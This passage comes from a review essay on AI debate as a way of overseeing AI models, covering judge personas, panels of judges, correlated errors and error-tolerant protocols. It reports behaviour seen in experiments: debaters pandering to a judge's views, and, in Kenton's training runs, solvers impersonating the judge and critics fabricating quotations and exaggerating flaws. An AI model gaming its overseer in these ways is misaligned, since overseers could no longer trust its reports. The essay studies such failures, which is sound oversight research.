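Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas copied from the people in their COVID-19 experiment, including their age, education, politics and views on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. After debates, these judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters did not know the persona and 78.5% when they did. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

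Carro's judges did much worse, averaging between 51% and 61% after debates under the system prompt. This is largely because the experiment gave half of them a false belief that made the false answer more plausible, whereas Rahman's personas were less closely tied to the claims. Carro and colleagues suggest that the studies may also differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models had learned in training. Rahman's overall figures combine mainstream and sceptical personas, so they can't show whether the two groups' views diverged.

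It is not clear why a persona would make GPT-4o more accurate. Personas did not make the model's verdicts after debates more like those of the people it was imitating. Judge and person agreed 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. If their errors were unrelated, a judge with 77% accuracy and one with 70% would already agree about 61% of the time. After consultancies, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. But a developer should not rely on persona judges to find out whether real people would diverge over a debate.

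### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

Rahman's debaters had assigned sides, so knowing the judge's persona could change only how they argued. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, let debaters choose a side. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked it to choose a side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

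The models often switched to the side that suited the judge described to them, but they switched much less when they received no description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was supposed to be objective, so the experiment shows which side debaters choose to argue but doesn't test whether pandering works.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they originally favoured. This is some evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the questions had no agreed answers and "lying" here meant arguing against one's own earlier choice. But a different model, GPT-5-chat, rated the arguments that went against the debaters' own views as clearer and more relevant. The debaters also had limited influence on the judge, which picked the same side about 85% of the time on average across 24 judgments of each question with different debaters and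 orders. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but one side may also have been easier to defend.

This matters for the original version of debate, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both choose the one the judge already favours, neither argues against it. A protocol can avoid this by assigning sides or by rewarding one system for attacking the other's answer.

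### Checking a criticism instead of trusting it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge that has no assigned belief. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model could agree or disagree. A weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the solver defended the answer it had found, so consultancy was not disadvantaged by having to defend assigned false answers.

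The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked something out independently.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
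|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers, though the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Because both conditions were missing from the same two pairings, these results can't show which one matters more.

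In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each outcome. One program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The root's subtree has size 3 and the other two subtrees have size at least 1 each, so the total is at least 5. The judge, who had accepted the program without a critic, now rejected it.

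In the other example, a critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge made a table of checks that included a special rule for that case, although the program contained no such rule, and confidently dismissed the criticism.

Checking could also prevent the kind of divergence seen in the water study. Once a judge has worked out that the total must be at least 5, the critic's honesty no longer matters, so a judge who trusts the critic and one who doesn't should agree. However, Elasky and colleagues did not test judges with opposing beliefs, and a judge can't check a health agency's motives by working through a small example.

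Most of the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. This result may not hold when training rewards debaters for finding a judge's weaknesses.

### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic against a judge model that never changed. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself, and the model in training soon overtook it. Adding a critic raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% peak reached by training directly on the answer key.

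Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which may matter more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. In the runs without a critic, 30% of the way through training, the solver was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its responses. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

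The critic was not especially honest either. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney. Developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they can tolerate a critic that lies if the solver learns to answer correctly. The researchers still worried about the critic's use of capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws to impress the judge.

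The solver also learned through reward to ignore the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers, and it reached roughly the same peak accuracy as before. A frozen judge gets no reward for abandoning a belief that its prompt assigns. If it ruled like Claude's erroneous judges, who were right 8.1% of the time after debates, an honest debater would average a reward of −0.84, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training would then teach the debaters to agree with the false belief.

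A critic that can identify correct solutions may still struggle to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic in two separate experiments. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it became accurate. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. But in debates with a weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily misled even though the transcript included the solution.

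## What panels of judges do with the same debate

If a verdict depends on the judge's background beliefs, a developer could have several judges read the same debate and accept the majority's verdict. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each judge picks the correct answer with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one judge was wrong tells you nothing about whether another was. For an odd number of judges n, the majority is right with probability

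$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the panel grows, this probability rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

| Independent judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

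So a panel needs judges who are better than chance as well as independent. A false background belief can undermine both conditions.

Suppose the tap water is safe and the health agency is honest, but 60% of the people in a developer's recruiting pool distrust the agency. Judges who trust it say "safe", and the rest say "unsafe". A judge picked at random is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of seven judges is right 29% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 judges is right only 2% of the time. Adding judges makes the verdict more likely to follow the pool's majority opinion of the agency, which is false here. If the majority opinion is true on half of all topics and false on the other half, a panel of any size is right 50% of the time on average, the same as one judge.

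A panel made of copies of one AI model may share a belief completely. Suppose the belief is true on 60% of topics, and each copy judges correctly 90% of the time when the belief is true and 15% when it is false. Each copy is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of seven copies is right 99.7% of the time when the belief is true but only 1.2% when it is false, so it is right 60.3% of the time overall, compared with 71% for a majority of seven independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

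### How much AI judges' errors overlap

Developers might hope to avoid this by using models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, measured the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, and converted it into an effective number of independent votes:

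$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

With a correlation of φ = 0.391, the k = 9 judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent votes.

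In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of these shared errors may have been defensible readings that most annotators rejected, but the pattern was similar on a task where models compared two answers to a request.

Errors overlap even more among copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels made from one of the Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, five copies count as 1.04 independent votes. On one test, accuracy was 46.3% with one copy and 48.2% with five.

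### People who vote

Carro and colleagues studied panels that judged debates, unlike those models, and started with human judges. They formed 72 groups of three from participants who had separately read the same debate, and counted the votes each group would have cast. They also tried weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that one judge at 90 outweighs two at 40.

| Groups of three people | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
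|---|---|---|
| All 72, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| All 72, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| 36 with a grounded majority, majority vote | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 36 with an erroneous majority, majority vote | 19.4% | 41.7% |

Both overall gains are statistically significant (p = 0.028). Most of the improvement came from the debates, since the 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points individually. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual verdicts were right after the debates. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved.

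The two kinds of group in that average differ by more than 40 points. Most groups with a mistaken majority still chose the wrong answer. Weighting votes by confidence helped a little, but its advantage over a simple majority after the debate came from only two of the 72 groups.

In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion. The gain from the debate was not statistically significant. During the discussion, about as many people abandoned a right answer as corrected a wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each deliberated with two AI judges, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

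Voting produced a larger gain than deliberation because the voting groups started lower. The voting groups finished at 62.5% and the people who deliberated at 62.2%, so voting did not clearly produce better verdicts.

### Panels of AI judges

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or false general belief in its prompt. Every panel had a majority of one (2–1 with three judges, 4–3 with seven), and half of the panels had a grounded majority. In some panels, all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In others, the judges came from five models and each was also given a persona.

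| Panel | Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 copies | Majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies | Deliberation, consensus required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies | Deliberation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies | Deliberation | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse judges | Deliberation | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
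| 7 diverse judges | Deliberation | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

(The rows for deliberation without a required consensus give the accuracy of individual judges, and the others give the accuracy of panels.)

In this table, only the fall when panels had to reach a consensus and the rise when seven diverse judges deliberated are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The panels' average accuracy was near 50% largely because of the study's design. The belief that the researchers had given to most of the judges usually decided the verdict. When three copies voted after a debate, panels with a grounded majority were right 95.5% of the time, and panels with an erroneous majority were right 12.1% of the time. With seven copies, the figures were 91.9% and 20.7%.

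Larger panels were not significantly more accurate under any procedure. But they were also more evenly divided, so this result does not show what happens when a developer adds judges from the same population. A seven-judge panel with roughly the same proportions as a 2–1 panel would split 5–2. In a 4–3 panel, one judge who changes sides can reverse the verdict, which may be why the larger panels followed the majority's belief slightly less often.

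Requiring consensus lowered accuracy, but much of the loss may come from panels that never agreed, which Carro and colleagues counted as wrong. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels with a grounded majority and barely changed in the others. Overall, the panels gave 19 fewer right answers out of 386, and about 16 panels never agreed.

### Why debate and deliberation had opposite effects

In panels of three copies that deliberated without having to agree, reading the debate moved judges towards their assigned beliefs. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, and erroneous judges' fell from 10.9% to 3.9%. Deliberation then more than reversed both changes, lowering grounded judges' accuracy to 84.7% and raising erroneous judges' to 15.3%.

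Every judge had a speaker on their side during the debate, but a judge outvoted 2–1 in deliberation had no ally. About 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% and 5% did. Both grounded and erroneous judges gave way, so both groups' averages moved towards the middle while overall accuracy hardly changed.

It can be rational to give way to a majority whose members know something you don't, as in Aumann's theorem. These judges had little reason to do so, because they were copies of one model and had read the same transcript. Their disagreement mostly reflected the beliefs that the researchers had put in their prompts, so being outvoted gave a judge very little evidence about supersonic aircraft.

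Being right gave judges in the minority no clear advantage either. In panels of three copies, grounded judges in the minority abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while erroneous judges in the minority adopted it 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive here, or that erroneous judges may commit more strongly to their assigned belief, but the difference is not significant after they correct for multiple tests. The difference reversed in diverse panels. With seven judges, 27.8% of erroneous judges in the minority adopted the right answer, and 11.1% of grounded ones abandoned it.

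Weighting AI judges' votes by confidence is risky. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict from grounded judges, the correct verdict had the higher confidence 83–89% of the time. In pairs from erroneous judges, it did so only 10–37% of the time, because these judges were less confident when they went against their assigned belief.

### What made the diverse panels better?

Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so their results don't show which change helped. The diverse panels were also about 9 to 11 points more accurate before they read anything. Some of their members knew more about the topics than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

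Erroneous judges in diverse panels also followed their assigned belief less closely than those in other panels. They may have adopted the right answer more readily because they had never fully taken on the false belief. Diversity might still matter, but a fair test would need to compare panels whose members started out equally accurate and equally committed to their beliefs. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with diverse panels, so it is unclear whether these judges needed to talk to each other.

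### Crowds that improved by sharing answers

A more encouraging study of groups, by Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), tested whether people who share a political party amplify each other's errors. Its two online experiments had 2,240 participants in total, according to the news site Inverse. Participants estimated the answers to factual questions on politically charged subjects, and could revise their estimates after seeing those of members of their own party. The estimates became more accurate, and those of the two parties moved closer together, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*. Becker cautioned that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups trying to stir up controversy might behave differently.

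Such benefits are not guaranteed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that other studies have found herding and systematic bias when people see each other's answers. As its title suggests, the effect of social influence depends partly on the group's initial estimates.

People can also exchange reasons instead of just numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions, and afterwards everyone could revise their own estimates.

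The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging all 1,400 initial estimates. A second attempt without discussion reduced error by less than 3%. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more different between groups, so combining several groups cancelled out some of their errors. When the researchers took each revised estimate from a different group, the error fell by a further 26% on average.

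Carro's discussions followed a similar structure but did not help, possibly because Carro and colleagues measured individuals after a single discussion and never combined several groups. Navajas and colleagues also found that only one or two groups did no better than averaging the same number of people's separate answers. Discussion may also have had less to add because Carro's judges had already read a debate that gave the case for each side.

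The type of answer also matters. If everyone in a group underestimates a quantity, their average can still move towards the truth as people with poor estimates revise them. A verdict has only two options, so a panel whose members all choose the wrong one cannot become partly right by moving towards its own average. Both crowd studies are therefore weak evidence about debate verdicts, though they are better evidence about debates in which the judge estimates a quantity.

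Neither study required people to decide whether to trust a disputed source. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated agents who wanted only to be accurate but had little basis for judging their sources' reliability. These agents could polarize by communicating, and the problem was worse in larger networks. Judges who disagree about the health agency might likewise start to doubt each other.

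### Is a split panel useful information?

A majority vote discards the margin, which a developer could use to judge how reliable the verdict is. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether a split also shows that the answer depends on an auxiliary belief. Independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will often disagree by chance, and seven such judges will be unanimous only 3% of the time. A split is evidence of different background beliefs only if judges with different beliefs disagree more often than judges with the same beliefs.

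Carro's single-judge results can be used to estimate roughly how often two judges would disagree after a debate, assuming that judges err independently given their beliefs. Two people would disagree 52% of the time if one held a grounded belief and the other an erroneous one, compared with an average of 46% if they shared a belief. A disagreement between people is therefore very weak evidence that their general beliefs differ. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures are 86% and 14%, so a disagreement is about six times as likely when the judges' assigned beliefs differ as when they match.

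A developer can learn more by asking each judge about the auxiliary belief. If those who trust the health agency all say "safe" and those who distrust it all say "unsafe", the developer has probably found what divides them. Asking the same people again would help rule out chance. This narrows the question to whether the agency can be trusted, though it doesn't show which side is right.

Voting on that narrower question can change the outcome. Suppose the agency's study proves the water safe only if the agency is honest and sampled the whole town. One judge accepts both claims, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Two of the three judges accept each claim, so a panel that votes on the claims separately will find that the study proves the water safe. If the panel votes on the conclusion, it will find by two votes to one that the study does not prove the water safe.

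Unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems, because judges who all share a false belief may never disagree about it. When Kohli's models all agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

More discussion does not necessarily resolve a split. In the experiment that combined one person with two AI judges, the AI judges in each room were assigned opposite beliefs. They gave the same answer in 36.0% of rooms before the debate, and in 33.7% both after the debate and after deliberating.

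## Changes to judges and protocols that could reduce divergence

Voting and discussion did little to correct the false background beliefs behind many wrong verdicts. A developer could instead have debaters argue about those beliefs, adopt rules that tolerate some wrong answers from the judge, look for better judges, or ask judges for something other than a verdict.

### Settling the auxiliary belief first

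If two judges diverge because they disagree about an auxiliary belief, the debaters could settle that belief before debating the main claim. The death-penalty network that Jern and colleagues built shows how much this would achieve. Alice thinks the death penalty deters crime and that most experts deny it, while Bob thinks the opposite on both points. After they both read one study that finds deterrence and one that does not, their views move further apart.

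Now suppose the debaters first convince both judges that most experts believe in deterrence. A conflicting pair of results has a probability of 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.25 if they are wrong, so both judges use a likelihood ratio of 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

If the debaters instead convince both judges that most experts deny deterrence, the two probabilities swap places and the ratio is 0.25/0.09, or 2.78. Alice starts at odds of 4 to 1, so her odds become 1.44 in the first case and 11.1 in the second. Bob starts at 1 to 4, and his odds become 0.09 and 0.69. In probabilities:

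| | Before the studies | After, with the experts' view unsettled | After, if both accept that experts believe in deterrence | After, if both accept that experts deny it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Bob | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Once Alice and Bob agree on what the experts believe, they update in the same direction, but they still give opposite verdicts because their priors differ. A second pair of studies with the same results would lead them to the same verdict. Alice would fall to 0.34 if both judges think the experts believe in deterrence, and Bob would rise to 0.66 if both think the experts deny it. The shared verdict therefore depends on what they accepted about the experts. If a debater had persuaded them of something false about the experts, more evidence of this kind would push both judges the wrong way.

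The judges can update in the same direction without agreeing exactly on how likely the experts are to believe in deterrence. In this network, the pair of studies raises belief in deterrence for any judge who puts that probability below 50%. If the debaters lowered Bob's estimate of it from 0.8 to 0.4, the studies would raise his belief in deterrence from 0.20 to 0.23, as they do Alice's.

However, judges may also diverge about whether to trust the experts. One debater might cite a survey of criminologists, and the other might reply that a campaign group chose whom to ask. The debaters would then have to argue about the campaign group, and so on, until they reach something that both judges interpret in the same way, such as a calculation they can follow or a quotation they can check.

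A reliable record of where claims come from might provide some of this common ground. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a grant for a system that tracks the provenance and trustworthiness of web data. LawZero, the non-profit building it, wants to help an AI model separate fact from opinion. Debate judges could use something similar, but a judge who distrusts the health agency might also distrust a system that rates the agency as trustworthy.

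In the most relevant experiment so far, Carro and colleagues showed judges a debate on one question and then asked them another question about the same technology. The judges' accuracy on the second question was not significantly above chance. The same materials would allow a more direct test, in which debaters argue first about whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft and then about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights.

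### Letting a debater overrule some answers

Judges may also hold false beliefs that nobody has noticed. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a protocol that tolerates some errors even when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes only that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before they begin, Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The set must be small:

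$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left(R(x)=1\right)\le\varepsilon$$

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions, and R(x) equals 1 if Bob may overrule the answer to question x.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If people answer no more than ten questions wrongly, Bob can correct them all, so human error will not help Alice win with a false statement. But Bob can also overrule right answers, so Alice needs more support than in an ordinary debate. If her case that the tap water is safe depends on one human judgement that the health agency is honest, Bob overrules it and she loses. If it depends on a majority of 31 independent tests, and people accept all 31 as sound, Bob can overturn only ten and she still wins.

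Irving guarantees that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions. He was less sure what happens with debaters of limited ability.

This would also help with some disagreements between judges. Suppose two judges would disagree on at most ten of the 1,000 questions. If Alice can win before the first judge even when Bob overrules ten answers, she can also win an ordinary debate before the second judge, because Bob could have used his overrules to substitute the second judge's answers wherever the two disagree.

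Bob cannot write a list that covers every possible question, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the statement under debate. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether Bob may overrule the answer to a particular question. Cliff restarts from the same saved state each time, which keeps the answers consistent. The protocol also checks a random sample of questions to make sure that Cliff is not rejecting too many. These checks take no human time, but Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

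### Which questions, and how many errors?

The fraction ε means little until someone specifies the distribution μ. It could cover the questions that people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters put to them, which could be very different. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters learn to steer half the debates towards that 1%, people will be wrong about half the time. Developers can observe which questions debaters ask, but this doesn't tell them how many of the human answers are wrong.

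The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this second problem in a comment on Irving's post, asking how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the human one. Irving suggested that, where more resources make people more accurate, developers could compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the protocol rejects so many sound arguments that it stops being useful, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the protocol useful instead of by what is safe. The first option also has a weakness, because the larger team may make the same mistakes. If everyone on it wrongly distrusts the health agency, the comparison will miss all the resulting errors.

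Dai also doubted that many true statements could survive Bob's interference. Dai's analogy replaced the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate was about whether one particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her answer without the oracle. Irving did not address this analogy in his reply.

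The same thing could happen in the water debate. If only five of the 1,000 questions concern the health agency, ε easily covers a judge's false belief about it. But Bob can then overrule all five answers in every such debate, so Alice can never win by relying on the agency's evidence, even before a judge who rightly trusts it. The protocol therefore avoids some wrong verdicts but leaves more true statements unproven.

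Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too crude. Tired or rushed people make fairly random mistakes, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a particular direction. The error rate ε may therefore depend on how the debaters behave, and a value measured before training may be too low afterwards.

Irving himself gives an example of a bias that a small ε might not cover, which is people's tendency to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and in debates about whether such schemes work, this optimism could affect most of the important questions.

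*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes a related approach for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The person accepts it only if it passes a series of checks. Whoever applies the method must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. This separates errors due to weak checks from errors in carrying them out, but someone still has to estimate both limits.

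Changing the protocol alone may also bring little further improvement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol that covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but is simpler and has a stronger guarantee. It also proves that this protocol is "instance optimal", roughly meaning that no other protocol can do better on any given problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. Further progress would then require learning more about judges.

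### Finding and training better judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges". They took the idea from forecasting, where Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years. Brief training in probability also improved forecasts made one or two years later.

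Researchers can identify good forecasters once outcomes are known, but good judges are harder to identify when nobody can answer the questions independently. Irving and Askell suggested filtering judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, of people who have had more time, or of experts. They warned that good filters might not exist and that a filter could introduce its own bias. For example, if 60% of the people in a recruiting pool wrongly distrust the health agency, a filter that favours agreement with other judges will tend to remove those who trust it.

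A developer could instead test judges on questions with known answers, but this works only if skill carries over between subjects. Irving and Askell listed whether it does as an open question, noting that expertise often fails to transfer but that the ability to assess arguments might transfer better. A judge's trust in a particular source is a belief, not a skill, so a high score on physics debates is weak evidence of whether the judge is right to trust a health agency.

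Irving and Askell's informal trials suggest a simpler remedy, which is to let the judge speak during the debate. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge had misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions prove very little, but letting judges speak could help a debater discover a judge's false auxiliary belief. It would also show a dishonest debater which beliefs to exploit.

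Knowledgeable judges can correct errors that debaters miss, but Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as AI models learn more of what their judges know.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* turns many of these questions into a research agenda. It lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the causes of systematic human error, alongside limited attention and flawed reasoning. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident judges, pool judgements, or let judges talk to each other first. Debate experiments have produced mixed results on all three. The agenda also asks how weaker AI systems can best help human judges, and calls for people to act out protocols such as prover-estimator debate before AI systems are good enough to do so.

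In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 tasks, such as checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three people without AI assistance was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. On a further 12.7% of all tasks, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing perfectly between them would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time.

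People were less likely to correct a model's mistakes when it assisted them. In one version, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on tasks that Sonnet had got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another version, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on tasks that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

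These people were not judging debates, and no opponent challenged the AI's suggestions. But the result matters for any plan to give judges an AI assistant, since judges who use the same assistant may agree more often by adopting the same errors. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, and asking for their judgement before they see any advice.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that selecting and training judges will be enough. Most protocols break a hard question into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly. But in safety research, a part might be a question that experts disagree about, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues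 consider it an open question whether this is true for the hardest parts of safety research.

### Asking how strongly the evidence counts

A judge's verdict combines their prior with their view of the evidence. A developer could separate the two by asking each judge how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The ratio of these probabilities is the judge's likelihood ratio.

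Having judges report likelihood ratios works well when they differ only in their priors. The two water judges who trusted the agency gave opposite verdicts, but both would report a likelihood ratio of 4. A developer who based rewards on that ratio would give an honest debater the same reward with either judge.

Asking judges to report likelihood ratios does not resolve divergence. For the two death-penalty studies, Alice would report a ratio of 1.79 and Bob 0.56. A developer who averaged these on a logarithmic scale would get about 1 and conclude that the studies are neutral. Yet in this network the correct ratio is either 0.36 or 2.78, depending on what most experts believe. It would be better to ask each judge how strong the evidence would be if most experts believed in deterrence, and how strong it would be if they did not. Alice and Bob would give the same two answers, which would show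 that they disagree only about what the experts believe. The debaters would then know what to argue about next.

Some researchers have collected similar information or proposed collecting it. Irving and Askell used a questionnaire to ask judges how confident they were before and after reading a debate. A judge who goes from 0.5 to 0.8 moves from even odds to 4 to 1, which implies a ratio of 4 for the debate as a whole. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on an online forum, would have judges use a slider to rate how true each subclaim is and report their confidence before they pick a winner. A third AI system would flag subclaims that seem likely to exploit human biases. The judges' ratings would show which subclaims they doubt, but not what they think follows from those subclaims. Both water judges could be certain that the agency published its study and still disagree about what the study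 implies.

The ratios judges report may also be unreliable. People tend to rate arguments more highly when they already agree with the conclusion, so a judge's ratio may partly reflect the prior that the developer was trying to remove. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists anchoring among the distortions in human feedback. A number people have just seen can skew their own estimate, and a debater could exploit this by opening with an extreme figure.

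Combining ratios from several pieces of evidence is harder still. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own, but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose each paper would appear with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is not. Multiplying ten ratios of 2 gives 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each paper would appear with probability 0.8 whether or not the system is safe. The combined ratio falls to about 10:

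$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}}\approx9.9$$

If the starting odds were even, the probability that the system is safe would be 0.91 instead of 0.999. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle this shared uncertainty. They mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Jern and colleagues' diagrams are small examples of these networks. But someone has to choose the variables and probabilities, and judges may disagree about those too.

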